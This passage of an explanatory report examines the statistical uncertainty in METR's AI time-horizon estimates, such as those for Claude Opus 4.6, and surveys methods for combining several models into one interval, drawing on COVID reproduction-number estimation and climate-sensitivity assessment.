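The table shows the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under four curves. Barry gives the corrected figures and the percentage changes, and the approximate figures in the second column are calculated from these.

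| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected for timing errors | Private tasks only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, 99.5% maximum | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The correction reduces the ratio of the curves' highest estimate to their lowest from 1.4 to 1.15. Part of the apparent disagreement between the curves may therefore have come from their different sensitivity to errors in the task lengths.

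Barry says that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the published interval. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the lower limit of that interval as 5.3 hours, so two of the figures in the last column are just below it. Even when a new estimate falls inside the interval, the interval can still be too narrow, because the new estimate has its own sampling uncertainty. The published estimate is about 2.3 times its lower limit. If the same ratio applied to an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes, its lower limit would be about 2 hours 20 minutes, so an analyst who thought that estimate might be right would need a range that went well below 5.3 hours.

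### Is a longer task a harder task?

Time horizons are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined that relationship in October 2026, using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They took the shared-slope curve as their baseline because of how well it had predicted held-out tasks. In that model,

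log odds of success = ability − β × log t

where t is the human time. A doubling of t therefore always makes a task harder by the same amount. Their Model 1 drops this assumption:

log odds of success = ability − β × f(log t)

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end. It can be steep in one place and flat in another, but it can never fall. All 26 systems share the same f. Barry had also tried splines, without much success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because Barry used a separate spline for each system, with far fewer results to determine the shape of each one.

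Model 2 is a full item response model. A task's difficulty depends on f(log t), the task's family and the individual task, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The model also allows the results of repeated runs of a task to be correlated. Under the baseline, which treats runs as independent, an AI system would be expected to pass all its runs or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%.

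The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A system therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models using proper scoring rules, under which forecasters score best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a system passes a task 70% of the time. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, a forecast of 100% would have an average penalty of 0.30 and an honest forecast of 70% would have 0.42, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating. The Brier score squares the difference, so the honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a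 forecast of 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

They also used a rule that scores the time horizon directly. For the 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each pass on a longer task adds 0.2. A task that the system passes exactly 80% of the time therefore has the same average penalty whether it is just below the horizon (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16) or just above it (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). Moving the horizon away from that task's length in either direction makes the score worse, so the score is best when the horizon is where the system actually succeeds 80% of the time.

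Nguyen and Fithian used four scores: the Brier score, a logarithmic score, and the direct scores for the 50% and 80% horizons. They calculated each score in three ways, giving large task families a different weight each time, for 12 measures in all. They split the 79 families into five groups and scored each model's predictions for each group after fitting it to the other four. Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures, and the baseline beat METR's standard curve on 11.

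Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the period around GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for these systems are outside METR's original 95% intervals. But for most individual systems, there is too little data to say that the new statistical models predict better, and for the strongest systems all three statistical models give nearly the same curve. The analysis therefore changes the estimates for earlier systems more than those for current ones.

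METR's chart may be a good measure of ability with a slightly misleading scale in hours and minutes. Model 2 gives each AI system both an ability score and a time horizon. Once shifted and rescaled, the ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons do. A misleading scale would affect a safety threshold stated in hours, though it would hardly affect a ranking of AI systems.

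Another flat or steep stretch could lie beyond the longest tasks. A straight-line model would not show it, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots of task difficulty against human time alongside the time horizons. METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 found that METR's data are much less reliable for estimating the level of a system's capability than for estimating the trend. An error in the level makes the system's estimated capability too high or too low, while an error in the trend makes progress look too fast or too slow.

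A consistent error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that affects every task equally leaves the doubling time alone. Suppose the best time horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 hours in a year. That is two doublings, or one every six months. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, the true horizons would be 30 minutes and 2 hours, which is still two doublings. In symbols, a steady trend is

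log₂ h = a + (time ÷ D)

where D is the doubling time. Multiplying every horizon by c adds log₂ c to a and does not affect D.

The trend changes when the error depends on the length of the task. If the contractors took twice as long only on the long tasks, the horizon would really have risen from 1 hour to 2, and the doubling time would be a year. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. This possibility cannot be tested with the available data. If the 4-hour horizon should have been 6 hours, the doubling time would be about 4.6 months instead of 6.

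Barry's correction for timing errors also affects the trend, because it mainly lowers the horizons of the newest systems, but the effect is small over a long period. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. Those two points alone give a doubling time of about 4.7 months. If the Opus 4.6 horizon is really 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is about 5.1 months.

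The same correction can matter a lot over a short period. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. A rise from 5 hours to 12 in that time means the horizon doubled every two months, while a rise to 7 hours 38 minutes means it doubled every four. The correction would probably lower the Opus 4.5 figure too, which would shrink the difference, but the example shows how easily two neighbouring estimates can suggest an acceleration. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March considered this much too low. Later systems reached about 40 hours, so the forecast was too low whatever the exact figure for Opus 4.6.

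A reliable doubling time lets a developer convert an error in the estimated level into an error in the date a system crosses a threshold. If the level doubles every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, would move that date by about five months. The doubling time is little help in determining whether a system has already crossed the threshold.

Extending the trend into the future requires further assumptions. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's data with a Bayesian item response model. All four fitted almost equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different. A stable doubling time in the existing data therefore does not show that progress will continue at that rate.

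The trend also depends on which quantity the analyst tracks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the 50% horizon with the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

Some of that speed comes from the geometry. The new horizon is the point where the AI system's success curve crosses the human one. Suppose both are logistic curves with fixed slopes, β for the AI system and a smaller β′ for people. Each time the 50% horizon doubles, the crossing point moves by

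β ÷ (β − β′)

doublings. With slopes of 0.8 and 0.4, that is two doublings, so the new measure would grow twice as fast with no extra progress. As the slopes get closer together, the crossing point moves faster still, and it becomes more sensitive to small errors in either curve.

The next table lists the main uncertainties in METR's time horizons. "Newest systems" means the error mostly affects the latest estimates, and therefore the most recent part of the trend.

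| Source of uncertainty | Size | In the published interval? | What it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the collection | often a factor of 2 either way | yes | level |
| Shape of the success curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower; 80% horizon up to 100% higher | no | newest systems |
| Leaving out public tasks | usually 5–10%; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | partly | newest systems |
| Bias from random errors in human times | 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 | no | newest systems |
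| Extra spread from uncertain human times | intervals 14% wider | no | level |
| Consistently fast or slow contractors | a factor of 2.3 either way | no | level |
| Failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | no | level |
| Flat difficulty from 2 to 30 minutes | largest for horizons of 2–15 minutes | no | early part of the trend |
| Strongest people timed on the hardest tasks | unknown | no | trend |

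The percentages cannot be added up because several of the changes overlap, such as the noise correction and the choice of curve, and some have opposite effects. Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, and it is the one source that METR's interval includes. When METR re-estimated 14 AI systems on its enlarged collection in January 2026, most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals. This is a fairly weak test because the two collections shared many tasks.

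### Four abilities instead of one

All these analyses of METR's data give each AI system a single level of ability. So does the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as a single "general capability" scale. But most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems do the opposite. A single scale cannot rank people above these AI systems on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

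A Bayesian version of the index from the summer of 2026 has four abilities for each AI system. They correspond roughly to abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and the older question-and-answer tests. It also includes several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions. Leaving out an allowance for guessing, the expected score is

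σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are the abilities, the ws show how much each one counts on that benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the terms add up, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

The four-ability version predicts left-out scores far better than a one-ability version. However, only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the researchers fitted the model without further assumptions, different runs of the software found two different sets of abilities. The runs still disagreed after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything. The runs agreed only after the researchers also assumed that each new release in a family of AI systems tends to be better than the last.

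That second assumption is reasonable, but if a new system has few scores, its estimated ability comes partly from the expectation that it will be an improvement. An evaluator who uses the estimate to judge whether the new system is more capable than the old one has then assumed part of the answer.

Even with both assumptions, the best AI systems were probably above the average adult at abstract reasoning in six of the ten runs and below in the other four. Both groups of runs fitted the scores equally well and gave the same estimates for the best AI systems. They differed mostly in where they placed people, so this index compares leading AI systems with one another more reliably than with humans. Its prediction intervals were also too wide, since the real scores fell near the middle of them too often.

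An interval can also be wide because of how the analyst calculates it. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added uncertainty estimates to an item response model that uses a neural network to estimate ability, and covered 12 AI systems and 29,309 questions. Only 2 of the 66 pairs of systems had a clear winner, meaning a probability above 95% that one was more able than the other. With that many questions, the chance error in a system's overall accuracy is less than half a percentage point, so a shortage of data can hardly explain most of the uncertainty.

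Mandujano Reyes checked the uncertainty estimates against answers left out of the fit. When only the systems' abilities were uncertain, the predicted and actual success rates differed by about 5 to 7 percentage points on average. When the difficulty and discrimination of the questions were both uncertain, the gap was 18 to 26 points, and ten times as much data did not reduce it. Fixing the discrimination at its best estimate reduced the gap to about 8 points. However, this check only tests predictions of individual answers, and a model can predict those well even if its intervals for ability are too wide or too narrow.

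## Combining several models into one interval

Several of the curves that Barry fitted to METR's data predicted held-out tasks almost equally well but gave different time horizons for the same AI system. Reporting only one curve leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is right. Statisticians have several methods for combining the estimates instead, which differ in how they weight the models and what they assume about the models' errors.

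### Averaging the probabilities

In equal-weight pooling, each model supplies a probability distribution for the quantity, and the analyst averages the probabilities. If one model gives a 10% chance that the time horizon is above 20 hours and another gives 30%, the pooled chance is 20%. In symbols,

F(x) = (F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_k(x)) ÷ k

where k is the number of models and F₁(x) is the probability, under the first model, that the quantity is no more than x. The width of the pooled distribution follows from a simple rule:

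total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their estimates

The first term is mostly sampling uncertainty. The second is structural uncertainty, but only to the extent that the models on the list differ.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with two predictions of the number of cases in an outbreak. One has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. The average variance within the models is (100 + 25) ÷ 2 = 62.5. Each mean is 10 away from their average of 110, so the variance between the models is 100. The total variance is 162.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 12.7, larger than that of either prediction. The pooled distribution has two peaks, near 100 and 120.

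An analyst could instead average the two predictions percentile by percentile, which gives a single peak at 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. This method drops the disagreement between the models. When nobody can check the results against real outcomes, Howerton and colleagues recommend averaging this way if the models are noisy versions of one correct distribution, because the noise should cancel, and pooling if each model describes a different way the world might be. Two differently shaped success curves are different claims about how AI systems fail, so pooling seems the better default for time horizons.

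Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that if several different forecasts each have the right width, any pool (weighted average) of them is too wide. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One analyst knows the first part exactly and the other knows the second, so each correctly reports a variance of 1. If the two forecasts are weighted equally, the pool's variance averages 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the disagreement between the analysts. That is too large, because the pool's mean has an average squared error of only 0.5, compared with 1 for each analyst's estimate.

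In practice, models' own intervals are often too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why pooling works so well, since pooling widens the interval and makes up for the overconfidence. But pooling adds width only if the models disagree. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that a pool of overconfident experts with similar views may remain overconfident.

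### Weighting the models by the data

Equal weights take no account of how well each model explains the data. Bayesian model averaging does, by giving each model a weight of

weight = prior × p(data | model) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the models)

The prior is the probability the analyst gave the model before seeing the results. The term p(data | model) is the probability of the observed results under that model, averaged over the parameter values that the analyst thought possible. If two models have equal priors and the results have a probability of 0.004 under one and 0.001 under the other, their weights are 80% and 20%. The analyst then pools the two models' distributions with those weights.

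The weights must add up to 1, which leaves no probability for every model on the list being wrong. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) explains that a weight is the probability that a model is true, given the priors and assuming that one of the candidates is true. If none of the candidates is much good, a weight near 1 means only that one model is less bad than the rest.

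*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which every candidate model is wrong. The data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst does not know this and considers eight models, with means of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. If 100 observations average 3.4, the odds favour the model with a mean of 3 over the one with a mean of 4 by about 22,000 to 1. The combined estimate of the mean is then 3, with almost no uncertainty, although the true mean is 3.4. If the observations had happened to average 3.6, the odds would have been about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the model with a mean of 4.

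Real analyses show the same instability. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) revisited a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the samples, one version had a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine.

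Oelrich and colleagues trace the overconfidence partly to models that understate how variable the data are. METR's standard curve has this fault because it treats repeated runs of a task as independent. Suppose the result of one run favours one curve over another by 3 to 1, and the AI system gets the same result in all six runs of the task. Treating the runs as independent raises the odds from 3 to 1 to 3⁶ to 1, or 729 to 1.

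The weights can also depend heavily on priors that hardly affect the estimates. In another example from Yao and colleagues, a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and its prior has a standard deviation of 10. Raising that to 1,000 would barely move the estimate but would cut the model's weight by a factor of roughly 100. The weights also depend on which models are included, since adding a second copy of a model doubles its share relative to the others. Equal-weight pooling likewise favors models that appear in several versions. Three of the four curves for which Barry published noise-adjusted 50% horizons are versions of the logistic curve, so equal weights give the logistic family three quarters of the total.

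### Weighting the models by their predictions

Stacking looks for the mixture of models that predicts best, whether or not any of them is true. For METR's data, an analyst could run Barry's leave-one-family-out test and record the probability each model gives to every left-out result. The analyst then chooses the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that make the following average as large as possible:

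average of log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_kp_k)

Here p₁ is the probability the first model gave to a left-out result, and w₁ is that model's weight. Suppose the first of two models gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 on half the left-out results, while the second gives it 0.3, and the probabilities are swapped on the other half. Each model alone has a geometric average of about 0.52. An equal mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 every time, so its average is higher than either model's.

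Each result must be left out of the data used to predict it. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), which uses models of reading competency as an example, explains that this keeps a result from affecting its own prediction. Otherwise the most flexible model could get most of the weight.

In the example with eight wrong models, stacking converges to a mixture of them, and adding copies of a model doesn't change the combined prediction. Yao and colleagues found that stacking predicted better than Bayesian model averaging except in very small samples, where its weights were unstable. Their approximation of the probabilities for left-out observations was also poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. METR's tasks come from only about 80 families, few of which contain long tasks.

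A more basic difficulty is that nobody has ever observed a true time horizon, so an analyst can't leave some out to test the models. METR can leave out passes and failures, so the analyst could stack Barry's curves to predict whether an AI system will pass another task of the same kind. The analyst could reuse the stacking weights to pool the horizons, but those weights, like Barry's error scores, would mostly reflect tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

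### Treating the models like separate studies

Medical researchers often combine trials with random-effects meta-analysis. Each trial supplies an estimate and a standard error, s. The method assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of τ around some mean, and gives each trial a weight of

weight = 1 ÷ (s² + τ²)

If two trials have standard errors of 1 and 3 and τ is zero, the first gets nine times the weight of the second. If τ is 3, it gets only 1.8 times the weight, because even a precise trial is one draw from a varied set. The standard error of the weighted mean, SE, is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights.

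The method gives two intervals, and readers easily confuse them. The confidence interval is for the mean effect across trials. The prediction interval is for the true effect in a new trial of the same kind:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier t depends on the number of trials and is about 2.2 for 14 trials and 4.3 for four. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) proposed this formula and applied it to 14 studies of whether people with eating disorders find it harder to switch between tasks. The confidence interval for the average difference ran from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, clearly above zero. The prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74. The formula assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains, and a handful of trials is too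 few to test this assumption.

This would be a good way to combine results from several organisations that had each tested an AI system on their own tasks, with their own timings of people, but it is a poor way to combine several curves fitted to one organisation's data. The usual formulas treat the estimates' sampling errors as independent, whereas curves fitted to the same results share sampling error. The mean also has a different meaning. A treatment may really have different effects in different hospitals, so the average effect is worth knowing. But an AI system has at most one 50% time horizon on a given kind of work, and every curve may overestimate it. Higgins and colleagues quote a warning that treating systematic errors as independent, with an average of zero, "deserves extreme caution".

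### Four estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

Barry, at METR, corrected for errors in the human times and got four estimates of the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6: 7 h 38 min, 7 h 4 min, 7 h 51 min and 6 h 49 min. These estimates have no intervals because the correction takes so much computing. To illustrate the combining methods, we assume that each has the same spread as METR's published interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours.

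Time horizons vary by multiples, so the calculation uses natural logarithms. A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is log(66 ÷ 5.3) ÷ 3.92, or about 0.643. The four estimates, in hours, have logarithms of 2.033, 1.955, 2.061 and 1.919. These average 1.992, which corresponds to 7 h 20 min.

An analyst who treated the four estimates as independent would divide the standard deviation by √4, which gives 0.32 and a 95% interval of about 3.9 to 13.8 hours. Random-effects meta-analysis gives the same interval, because the estimates are so close together that its estimate of τ is zero. Twelve curves that agreed equally well would narrow the interval to about 5.1 to 10.5 hours, even with no new test results.

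With equal weights, the pooled variance is the variance within the models (0.643², or 0.4134) plus the variance between their estimates (0.0032). The total is 0.4167, which gives a standard deviation of 0.646 and an interval of about 2.1 to 26 hours. Disagreement between the curves accounts for less than 1% of the variance. By contrast, in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, a study of hospital admissions and other outbreak outcomes, a single model tended to capture less than half of the combined uncertainty.

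The wider interval is the reasonable one here because all four curves use the same AI system's runs on the same tasks, with the same recorded human times. If the collection includes too many long tasks that suit Opus 4.6, all four estimates are too high, and averaging them does not reduce that error. The closeness of the estimates also suggests that they share errors, since four independent estimates with a standard deviation of 0.643 would be this close together only about once in 700 times.

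Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much such estimates are worth. A set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. If k estimates are equally precise and every pair has errors with a correlation of ρ, that smaller number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The next table applies this formula to the four estimates.

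| Correlation between the errors | Equivalent number of independent estimates | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.9 to 13.8 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 to 19.9 hours |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.2 to 24.6 hours |
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 to 25.8 hours |

As k grows, the equivalent number approaches 1 ÷ ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, a thousand curves would be equivalent to only 1.11 independent estimates. Adding one estimate from a separate collection of tasks, timed on different people, would help more than adding any number of curves fitted to the same data. When models fitted to the same data agree, the choice between them hardly matters, but their agreement is little evidence that the answer is right.

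The interval of 2.1 to 26 hours is rough. It assumes the estimate could be off by the same factor in both directions, whereas METR's published interval runs from the estimate divided by 2.3 to the estimate multiplied by 5.5. Applying METR's ratios to 7 h 20 min gives about 3.2 to 40 hours. Neither interval includes the large uncertainty in the correction for timing errors.

### Reporting the full range instead

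An analyst could also list the models' results without combining them. The four point estimates span about an hour, but reporting only that range would mislead readers because it leaves out sampling uncertainty. A fairer range runs from the lowest of the four lower limits to the highest of the four upper limits. With the same assumed spread, that range is about 1.9 to 28 hours, only slightly wider than the pooled interval.

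The choice between pooling the models and listing their results matters more when the models disagree. Suppose nine models give a 1% chance that an AI system has crossed a safety threshold and a tenth gives 50%. With equal weights, the pooled chance is 5.9%, and 5 of those 5.9 percentage points come from the tenth model. Readers can see this only if they have all ten results, and they can then ask what the tenth model assumes and look for evidence about it. A list also needs no weights, which is an advantage when nobody can observe the outcome that would show whether the weights were good.

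The full range has no stated probability, it can only grow as people add models, and the most extreme model determines each end. Anyone who wanted to make a result look hopelessly uncertain could add a far-fetched model. Howerton and colleagues describe a remedy called exterior trimming, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities and averages the rest. In the example with ten models, trimming would lower the chance from 5.9% to 1%, which is an improvement if the tenth model contains a mistake but a dangerous error if only that model is right.

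Both approaches depend on which models the analyst includes. Without METR's public tasks, Barry's four corrected horizons were all between 5 and 6 hours. Pooling all eight estimates with the same assumed spread gives an interval of about 1.7 to 23 hours, and the variance between estimates is almost nine times as large as before. Including or excluding the public tasks therefore matters more than the choice among the four curves, although METR's bootstrap allows for some of that difference.

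It is probably best to publish each model's estimate and interval alongside the pooled interval. Howerton and colleagues suggest checking whether the decision changes with the method of combining. For a threshold of 40 hours, the decision would depend on how the analyst handled Opus 4.6. The pooled interval ends well below 40 hours, the lopsided version ends at almost exactly 40, and METR's published interval extends to 66.

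## How epidemiology and climate science combine models

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government regularly published a range for the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Climate scientists publish ranges for equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Nobody can observe either quantity directly. The epidemiologists averaged estimates of R from many models. The climate scientists instead multiplied the probabilities from different kinds of evidence, which can give a much narrower range if the kinds of evidence are independent.

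### Many estimates of R

An epidemic grows when its effective reproduction number, R, is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. In Britain, several universities and government agencies estimated R with their own models. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 of these models. Some simulate a population as it moves through the stages of infection, some simulate individual people, and others calculate R statistically from recent counts. Some teams fitted their models to positive tests or infection surveys, some to hospital data, and some to a mixture.

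Two models can disagree about R even when they agree on how fast infections are rising or falling. To get from the growth rate to R, a modeller needs the generation time, which is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If generation times follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like shape with a longer tail on the right, then

R = (1 + r/b)^a

where r is the daily growth rate, a and b set the shape of the distribution, and the average generation time is a/b. Suppose infections are falling by 3% a day and a is 4. With an average generation time of 5 days, R is 0.86. With 7 days, R is 0.81.

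If infections are level, the growth rate r is 0 and the reproduction number R is 1, whatever the generation time. The assumed generation time therefore affects how far R is from 1, but not whether R is above or below 1.

### From many models to one published range

Maishman and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)*, set out the method for combining the estimates. As Manley and colleagues describe it, the calculation went as follows:

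1. Each team submitted five percentiles for R: the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th.
2. The analysts took the median as the model's estimate. They measured the gaps from the median to the 5th and 95th percentiles and divided the larger one by 1.645 to get a standard error, s. For a model with a median of 0.85 and percentiles of 0.75 and 1.00, s is 0.15 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.09. Very lopsided estimates got a separate correction.
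3. They fitted a random-effects model to estimate μ, the average across models, and τ², the variance between models.
4. They gave every model the same weight and calculated a 90% confidence interval for μ.
5. They rounded the lower limit down and the upper limit up, to one decimal place.

With k models and equal weights, the interval in step 4 is

average of the estimates ± 1.645 × √((τ² + average of s²) ÷ k)

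A standard meta-analysis would have given more weight to the models with smaller standard errors. Manley and colleagues rejected this because the teams represented uncertainty in different ways, and a model with a small standard error is not necessarily accurate. If a team had left out a source of error, its model would have received more weight.

The modellers also met every week to check the results and explain their estimates. They excluded a model only if it had a clear error or its behaviour made no epidemiological sense, and they required at least three models for a published range.

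For 21 April 2021, the combined interval for R in England was 0.81 to 0.93. Rounded outward, it became 0.8 to 1.0, the range in the *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) from SPI-M-O, the group of modellers advising the government. Because infections take time to show up in tests and hospitals, the estimate described transmission around 6 April, before England relaxed its restrictions on 12 April. SPI-M-O warned that its estimates of R were not robust enough to guide policy on their own.

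The rounding made the range two thirds wider. It also hid that the calculated upper limit, 0.93, was clearly below the threshold of 1. The published limit was 1.0, and a reader could not tell whether the calculation had given 0.91 or 1.00. Rounding outward is an easy way to guard against false precision, but near a threshold it would be better to also publish the probability of being above it.

### A narrow interval around a disagreement

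The interval is for the average across models, so it narrows as models are added, even if they all use the same data. Suppose the estimates from 12 models average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.05. The method gives an interval of 0.85 to 0.95, which would narrow to 0.88 to 0.92 with 48 equally varied models. With the 12 models, the 90% prediction interval for another model of the same kind is 0.73 to 1.07. This prediction interval is a better guide to structural uncertainty, and it includes values above the threshold.

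The method also assumes that the models' errors are independent. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* explains that the analysts treated the outputs as independent expert opinions because the groups used different model structures and data and had limited contact with one another. This assumption is more reasonable here than it would be for several curves fitted to METR's results, but several of the British models used the same counts of positive tests.

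In September 2021, the type of data made a large difference. Manley and colleagues recalculated the 90% intervals with different weights and different subsets of models:

| Models and weights | 6 April 2021 | 14 September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All models, equal weights | 0.81–0.93 | 0.91–1.07 |
| All models, equal weight for each type of data | 0.82–0.93 | 0.86–1.04 |
| All models, equal weight for each type of model | 0.80–0.94 | 0.90–1.07 |
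| Only models fitted to cases | 0.81–0.90 | 0.98–1.15 |
| Only models fitted to hospital data | 0.78–1.02 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Only models fitted to a mixture | 0.74–1.00 | 0.72–1.12 |

In April, the choice made little difference. In September, the models fitted to case data suggested the epidemic was probably growing, while those fitted to hospital data suggested it was shrinking, and the two intervals did not overlap. The combined interval covered the gap between them but excluded the outer end of each.

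Both groups may have been partly right. Schools had just reopened, and young people rarely need hospital treatment, so hospital data could miss infections spreading among them. In that case, the two groups of models were estimating R in somewhat different populations, and a single average would hide that the epidemic was growing in one and shrinking in the other.

Rounding 0.91–1.07 outward gives 0.9 to 1.1, but the *Epidemiology Modelling Review Group (EMRG) consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021) gave 0.8 to 1.1 for England. The reason for the difference is unclear. The statement came from UKHSA, the government's health security agency, which had taken over the estimates by then.

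Manley and colleagues could not say which models had been right, because nobody observed R. They found a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the published estimates of R and the later rate of change in cases. This is fairly weak support for the estimates, since the models were fitted to similar data and the researchers chose the time lag that gave the highest correlation.

Forecasts of hospital admissions, hospital occupancy and deaths are easier to check. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* compared forecasts for four to six weeks ahead with what happened between November 2021 and December 2022. The combined forecasts were closer to the data than the individual models' forecasts when the epidemic was growing or declining. This is evidence that combining epidemiological models helps, but a model can forecast admissions well and still estimate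 R wrongly.

### Three kinds of evidence about the climate

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, estimated climate sensitivity by combining evidence from physical processes, the historical record and the distant past. Earlier studies had sometimes appeared to disagree only because they defined climate sensitivity differently, so Sherwood and colleagues began by defining it exactly. Their measure, S, is an estimate of the long-run warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, based on the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling. In climate simulations, the traditional equilibrium sensitivity is on average about 6% higher than S.

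The physics starts with energy. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts per square metre. As the planet warms, it sends more energy back to space, until the energy it sends out again equals the energy it absorbs. If it loses an extra L watts per square metre for each degree of warming, then

S = 4 ÷ L

Every kind of evidence can therefore be expressed as evidence about L.

The evidence about physical processes comes from satellite and weather observations and from detailed simulations of clouds. Scientists estimate how each part of the climate responds to warming and add up the effects. For example, more water vapour traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Sherwood and colleagues used this method to estimate L at 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That gives an S of about 3.1°C, but raising or lowering L by one standard deviation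 gives 2.3°C or 4.7°C. The range for S is lopsided because L is in the denominator.

The historical estimate of L comes from comparing the warming since industrialisation with the change in energy that caused it. The estimate is 1.07, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The record is hard to interpret, partly because haze from pollution has offset an uncertain amount of the warming. Some already warm regions have also warmed especially fast, which probably made clouds reflect more sunlight and held down the global temperature. If that pattern fades, future warming will be stronger than a simple reading of the record suggests.

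For the distant past, Sherwood and colleagues relied mostly on the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the Earth was 3 to 7°C colder than in recent preindustrial times, and on a period about 3 million years ago when it was 1 to 5°C warmer. The cold period suggests a sensitivity of about 2.5°C and the warm one about 3.2°C. They write that a sensitivity of 6°C would require an ice age at the cold end of the estimates and ice sheets with less than half the cooling effect found in most studies. A sensitivity of 1°C would require an unusually mild ice age and ice sheets with two to four times the usual estimate of their cooling effect.

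### Multiplying the evidence

The three kinds of evidence come together through Bayes' rule:

p(L | all the evidence) ∝ p(L | processes) × p(historical record | L) × p(distant past | L)

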